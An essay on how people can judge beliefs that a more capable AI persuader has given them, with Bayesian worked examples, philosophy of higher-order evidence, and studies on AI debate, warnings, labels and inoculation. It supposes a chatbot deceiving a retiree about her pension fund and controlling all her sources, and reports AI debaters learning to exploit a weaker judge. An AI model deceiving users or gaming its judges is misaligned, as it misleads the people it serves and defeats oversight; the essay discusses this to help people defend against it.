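The ideal of following an argument wherever it leads goes back to Socrates. John Stuart Mill supported it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that someone who can't answer the other side's case has no grounds for preferring their own. Taken literally, this would require anyone who met a good enough arguer to give up almost everything they believe. They would even have to give up the belief that things move, since hardly anyone can say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible.

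In *Online Papers*, Thomas Kelly summarises a more modest version of the ideal from his 2011 article, in which following the argument involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness". "Modal" refers to what could or would happen in other circumstances. On a natural reading, it matters both whether a person's present belief is reasonable and whether they would have responded reasonably to different arguments.

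This ideal doesn't require anyone to accept every argument they can't answer. A person who rejects Zeno's arguments against motion because they can see things moving is responding to evidence, and would believe something else if the evidence were different. Kelly (2008) discusses how far philosophy could undermine ordinary beliefs in *Common Sense as Evidence*, and quotes David Lewis's view that it isn't philosophy's job to undermine them to any great extent. Treating common sense as evidence lets a person weigh it against a clever argument without ignoring either.

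A refusal is not rational if it would be the same whatever anyone said. If a woman would reject every argument against her religion, however good, then her continued belief is no evidence about whether those arguments are good. She might still be right, but she would believe just as firmly if she were wrong. She can take an argument seriously without converting immediately, for example by saying what evidence would change her mind and asking people on both sides to look for it.

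### When the better arguer is right

A more capable reasoner who disagrees with someone may be right, so an argument that person can't answer isn't always a danger. A weak chess player whose computer program rejects his favourite move should normally accept the program's evaluation, even if he can't see what is wrong. The program has a strong record in games where bad moves lose, and it isn't designed to mislead him.

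Suppose a person is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a system that is right about such questions 99% of the time disagrees. If the system is honest and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, the person's confidence in their own answer should fall to about 4%.

Doubts about the system's honesty weaken this evidence, as with the politician's AI. If there is a 50% chance that the system would have disagreed whatever the truth was, the person should remain about 67% sure that they are right. Making the system infallible would hardly change this. If d is the chance that a system would disagree regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio of its disagreement can't exceed 1/d, however capable the system is.

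A person should therefore defer to a reasoner who has a good record on the same kind of question and whose answers would have been different if the truth had been different. The record has to include cases where the reasoner had something to gain by lying, and the politician's AI had few such cases. Expert communities can earn such a record when their members are independent and get credit for exposing each other's mistakes. Agreement among a thousand copies of one system provides much less assurance.

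The reasoner also needs the person's evidence. A man who spent the evening alone at home knows that he didn't rob a shop across town, even if a brilliant detective makes a case against him that he can't answer. The detective reasons better but doesn't have the man's memory of the evening.

Deferring to a system is different from being convinced by its arguments. A listener who can't check an argument gains little from hearing it. Their reason to accept the conclusion should be that a competent and honest reasoner believes it, which they could learn from a one-word answer. The full argument is most useful when the listener, or someone they trust, can look for mistakes in it. Someone who has no way to get the argument checked and doesn't know whether the system is honest should mostly keep their old belief and avoid irreversible decisions that depend on the new one.

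### Does the existence of a better arguer give a reason for doubt now?

People could also wonder whether they should already be less sure of a conviction if a system they have never met could talk them out of it. The answer depends on whether that system could also talk them out of true beliefs.

Imagine that a person is 90% sure of something and learns, from reliable tests on very similar people, that a particular system would talk them out of it:

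| How often the system succeeds against false beliefs | Against true beliefs | Credence in the conviction after learning this |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.32 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.9 |

If a system succeeds almost only against false beliefs, learning that it would talk a person out of a belief is nearly as good as hearing its case, so the person should change their mind without waiting for the conversation. The most frightening persuader, one that could talk anyone out of anything, gives people no such reason for doubt, because it would succeed whether their beliefs were true or false. Likewise, a pill that would make anyone believe they were Napoleon gives nobody a reason to think they might be.

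If the person thinks the system is equally likely to be the kind in the top row or the kind in the bottom row, their credence should fall from 0.9 to about 0.83. Tests on equally plausible true and false claims could help show which kind it is. GPT-4o had similar success arguing for and against conspiracy theories, so its ability to talk someone out of a belief would be weak evidence against that belief. Someone who only suspects that such a system might exist one day has learned even less.

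A universal persuader can still be a reason for doubt if it may have helped to form a person's present beliefs. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices her altitude. Lack of oxygen at that height impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and pilots there get such calculations right only half the time.

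Many philosophers think Aisha should now be much less confident, even though her calculation was correct. Others say her altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel she has, so she should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then do this on many flights, count each confident answer as a success, and conclude that thin air never affects her. That would be absurd, so it seems better for her to lower her confidence.

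A pilot on the ground who might fly too high tomorrow has no such reason to doubt today's calculations. Similarly, someone who could meet an irresistible persuader next year has no such reason to doubt their current beliefs. But a person who learns that such a system wrote much of what they have been reading for years is in Aisha's position, at least for the beliefs they formed from that reading. Some philosophers argue that the same is true of a believer who realises that they would have had a different religion if they had grown up elsewhere.

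How much doubt this justifies depends on how often people in the same situation are wrong. Half of the pilots at Aisha's altitude get the wrong answer, while an upbringing that gives people some false beliefs may still give them many true ones. Feeling certain doesn't help Aisha tell whether she is right, because pilots who are short of oxygen feel certain too. She also can't defend her calculation by saying that it gave the right answer, because she has reason to doubt that answer.

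## How could a persuaded person check the new belief?

People who want to know whether a persuader misled them have to rely on the beliefs the persuader left them with. Suppose Maria, who is retired, talks with a chatbot every evening for two months and becomes 90% sure that her pension fund is about to collapse. To judge whether the chatbot deceived her, she will draw on her opinions of the fund, the auditors who approved its accounts and the chatbot, all of which changed during those conversations. She would feel just as sure after a skilful deception as after an honest explanation, so she can't use her certainty to tell which one she got.

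Maria was in a better position before the conversations began, when she could still ask how far to trust whatever she might come to believe.

### Trusting a future self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984, the reflection principle, which requires people to treat their future selves as experts. Someone who supposes that they will be 80% sure of something next week should, on that supposition, be 80% sure of it now. Present credence should therefore equal expected future credence. A listener who updates by Bayes' rule and knows how a persuader picks its messages meets this condition automatically, but van Fraassen meant it as a requirement on everyone.

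In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen attacked the reflection principle by imagining a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle implies that a man who knows he will take the drug tomorrow should be 99% sure today that he can fly, which is absurd.

Van Fraassen had defended the principle with an argument about bets. Today the man would sell, for £1, a ticket that pays £100 if he can fly. After taking the drug he would buy the ticket back for £99, so he loses £98 whatever happens. But Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that this sure loss means only that he has reason to doubt his future self, not that his beliefs today are inconsistent. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the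 sirens.

In Briggs's version of the principle, a person should fully trust a foreseen change of mind only if they are certain that the evidence behind it will be true and that they will respond to it rationally. The drug violates at least one of these conditions. When the conditions nearly hold, the person should discount the foreseen belief slightly. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician called Persi is so eloquent that he can make you certain he knows how a fair coin landed. Beforehand, you are 90% sure that he does know. Out of 100 times that he convinces you of heads, he knows the result 90 times, guesses correctly 5 times and guesses wrongly 5 times. So before you meet him, you should think that if you end up certain of heads, the chance of heads is 95%.

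Maria could have made a similar calculation. Suppose she initially saw a 4% chance that the fund was in serious trouble, and estimated that two months of one-sided talk would convince her 90% of the time if the fund was in trouble and 30% of the time if it wasn't. Becoming convinced would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, so it should raise her credence only to 11%. Evidence she can check for herself should still move her from this figure, but the figure gives her a starting point that the conversations didn't influence, if she wrote it down before they began.

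People make mistakes without a persuader too, but those mistakes may roughly cancel out. In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) imagined Rational Joe, a character who, as Briggs explains, overrates evidence as often as he underrates it. Joe knows he is fallible, but he can still trust his future beliefs on average. A persuader removes this protection by pushing all the mistakes in one direction.

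Some changes of belief deserve full trust before they happen. Briggs describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. If she expects to get true evidence and respond to it sensibly, she should become less confident now.

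### What each check can detect

The simplest check for a persuaded person is to wait before acting on the new belief. Waiting can reveal a change that depended on flattery, tiredness or the pace of the conversation, and most of the AI's effect in the policy debates disappeared within months. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a belief that fades may still be true. The check also works only if Maria stops talking to the chatbot while she waits.

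If the new belief is true, waiting delays acting on it. Suppose leaving a sound fund would cost Maria £5,000, and staying a month too long in a failing one would cost her the same. If she trusts the 11% chance of collapse she wrote down, staying for a month has an expected cost of £550 and leaving has one of £4,450. If she trusts her present estimate of 90%, the expected costs are £4,500 and £500. Waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a collapse is below 50%.

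Maria can also verify a sample of what the chatbot told her. If it made 60 factual claims and 12 were false, checking 10 of them gives her a 91% chance of finding at least one falsehood. If only three were false, the chance is 43%. She has to pick the 10 at random, because a deceptive chatbot would offer references mainly for the claims that are true. A sample can't reveal what the chatbot left out. It could also lead her to reject a true conclusion, because even an honest adviser makes mistakes. If two of the 60 claims were wrong but the conclusion was right, she would still have a 31% chance of finding an error. She learns more from whether the errors all favour the same side than from finding a single one.

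Finding an error doesn't fully undo its effect. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes the "continued influence effect", in which false information stays in people's memories after a correction. Maria should therefore reconsider the whole case without the false claim, not just reject the claim.

A source that the chatbot doesn't influence can reveal what the chatbot left out as well as what it made up. Maria might ask an accountant who has never used the chatbot. She should ask what condition the fund is in, not whether the chatbot's arguments are good, because otherwise the accountant will start from the same one-sided selection of facts. However, established sources can be slow to recognise something new. Suppose a regulator would call the fund sound 95% of the time if it was sound and 50% of the time if it was failing. The regulator's reassurance should lower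 Maria's credence that the fund is failing only from 11% to about 6%. If she waited for the regulator to confirm a collapse before believing in it, she would miss half of the real ones.

A person can check whether their standards have moved by looking at reasons they wrote down beforehand. Maria might have noted that she would worry if a payment came late or the auditors refused to approve the accounts. If neither has happened and she is now convinced by financial ratios she had never heard of, the chatbot has changed what she counts as a warning sign. Dated notes can also reveal a drift too slow to notice week by week. They are less useful when the evidence that matters is of a kind nobody thought to list, because a person who accepts only the listed kinds can't learn that another kind matters.

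Finally, Maria could ask a system as capable as the persuader to argue that the fund is sound. If the persuader is far more capable than any human, this check has an advantage over the others because the opponent can look for omissions and bad inferences she would miss. A weaker opponent might lose the argument even if it was right.

### Debate before a human judge

Researchers have tested this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person who then decides, mainly to learn whether people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question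 them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which had about an even chance of being correct.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a single adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser was persuasive but not a very reliable guide to the truth. When it disagreed with judges, 74.7% of those who were wrong changed their answer, but so did 50.7% of those who were right.

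A judge can treat their own change of mind as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of wrong answers that judges corrected divided by the share of right answers that they abandoned. Rahman and colleagues' figures give these ratios:

| Format and the judge's initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, low | 61.5% | 11.8% | 5.2 |
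| Debate, moderate | 50.0% | 20.2% | 2.5 |
| Debate, strong | 33.3% | 13.1% | 2.5 |
| Single adviser, low | 53.6% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Single adviser, moderate | 46.5% | 35.6% | 1.3 |
| Single adviser, strong | 41.9% | 26.7% | 1.6 |

At every level of confidence, a judge's change of mind was better evidence that the new answer was right after a debate than after advice from a single adviser, mainly because fewer judges gave up right answers. But in the table, debate corrected fewer of the judges who were strongly confident and wrong than the single adviser did. That difference could be due to chance, but debate may have this drawback because an opponent can give people reasons to keep a false belief as well as a true one.

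A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on less familiar subjects. In it, 507 people judged questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Judges who started at 41.3% would have risen to 50% by tossing a coin, so more than half of the improvement after a debate could have come from people dropping a mistaken first impression. Their final accuracy was also not far above guessing.

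People's confidence was a better indicator of their accuracy after they had heard both sides. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, judges who had heard a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

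Several judges can also do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined small groups' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In another part of the experiment, letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help. Maria would probably do better to ask three friends separately than to have them discuss it as a group.

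A persuaded person might prefer to let another AI judge the new belief. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes something similar, a second model that monitors a conversation on the user's behalf. But when Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak assistant could therefore share the user's mistake or introduce a new one.

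None of these experiments used debaters far beyond human ability. Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, and that might remain true however capable both sides become. But Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which AI debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If both debaters can exploit a human judge's weaknesses, the result may depend more on which debater is better at it than on which one is right.

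### Warnings, labels and inoculation

Other protections prepare people before they meet a persuader. The most encouraging result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct such systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

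This seems to conflict with the conspiracy dialogues, where a warning did not detectably reduce the effect. But the two studies used different warnings and covered different topics. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political issues had reasonable arguments on both sides and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Perhaps people on their guard still accept a decisive rebuttal but give less weight to a one-sided case. That would be the ideal result, but nobody has directly compared how warnings affect the two kinds of argument.

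A warning that weakened all persuasion equally would not help anyone tell truth from falsehood. If an AI would have convinced 100 people of something true and 100 people of something false, halving its success would keep 50 people from adopting a false belief and another 50 from adopting a true one. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which is reassuring, but they did not test whether their warning also made people resist accurate information.

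More active training may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards, the odds that an AI would persuade them were 42% lower than in the control group. The result barely reached statistical significance, so the study needs repeating.

Labels that disclose AI authorship have done worse. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires them, while the US Congress did not pass two bills with a similar aim. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions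 by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten people believed the labels.

A label that identifies an AI as the author doesn't show how the AI picked its facts, and an AI can write an honest summary or a one-sided case. Labels therefore give readers little protection against false claims, but they also rarely lead readers to reject true ones.

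Psychological inoculation is meant to teach people to recognise misleading techniques. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes its two parts as a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. Inoculation can target a particular false claim or a general technique, such as an appeal to fear.

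*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. Its 19,735 participants, all aged 45 or over, watched either a football video or a short video about scapegoating, personal attacks or taking information out of context. Those who saw the inoculation videos were about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations better at telling manipulative posts from harmless ones. Participants took the test immediately after watching, and some of the researchers came from organisations that developed the videos.

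People taught to spot manipulation may not do so unless someone asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a video about emotional manipulation as they scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the researchers had written every post in the feed and built each one around that technique. It had no clear effect on sharing when the posts were real, or were invented but used a mixture of techniques. An earlier meta-analysis reported a modest average benefit from inoculation, but *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises serious doubts about its methods.

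Even good inoculation would probably help little against the AI persuaders tested so far, because they worked mainly by supplying facts. The most relevant lesson is about information taken out of context, but a viewer who has learned to suspect omissions still doesn't know what was left out. Inoculation could also make people reject some truths. For example, someone who has learned to distrust frightening language may dismiss an accurate warning.

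### When the sources are connected

Checks can fail together if they depend on the same source. Say Maria starts from the 11% she wrote down and consults a financial newsletter and an investment app. Each would report trouble 80% of the time if the fund was failing and 20% if it wasn't, and both now report trouble. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if they reached this conclusion independently, their combined ratio is 16. Her credence should then rise to 67%, high enough to justify leaving the fund.

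But suppose both reports took their conclusion from the same analyst. The second then adds nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and her credence should be 33%. If she thinks there is an even chance that they share a source, the ratio is 6 and her credence should be 43%. In both cases she should stay for now, although she has read the same two reports.

A persuaded person can check whether her sources are connected by asking what each one examined first-hand and tracing its references. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of a connection. Two accountants who work separately may well agree that a fund is short of money, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong founding date.

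Suppose that the chatbot also wrote the analyst's report, runs the investment app and answers the accountant's questions. Every source will confirm that the fund is failing, whether or not it is. A random sample of claims will turn up no errors, because the pages Maria uses to check them match what the chatbot says. If she waits, she will hear the same story from everyone she meets. The opposing debater may be a copy of the same system, arguing badly on purpose. Her old notes will show that she has changed her mind, but not whether she was right to. Each confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a hundred of them should leave her probability at 11%.

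To her, this looks much like a world in which the fund really is failing and honest sources all report it. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that everything she consults would confirm the collapse regardless of the truth, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, and no number of agreeing sources should raise her confidence in the collapse above 38%. Protecting herself against a persuader that may not have touched her sources would then keep her in the fund even if all of them were honest and right.

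Her best remaining evidence is whatever the chatbot can't produce or alter. If it predicted that payments would stop by June and the money still arrives in July, she can tell that the prediction was wrong without asking anyone. If it persuaded her only that the fund's directors secretly despise their customers, she may have nothing to observe that would test the belief.
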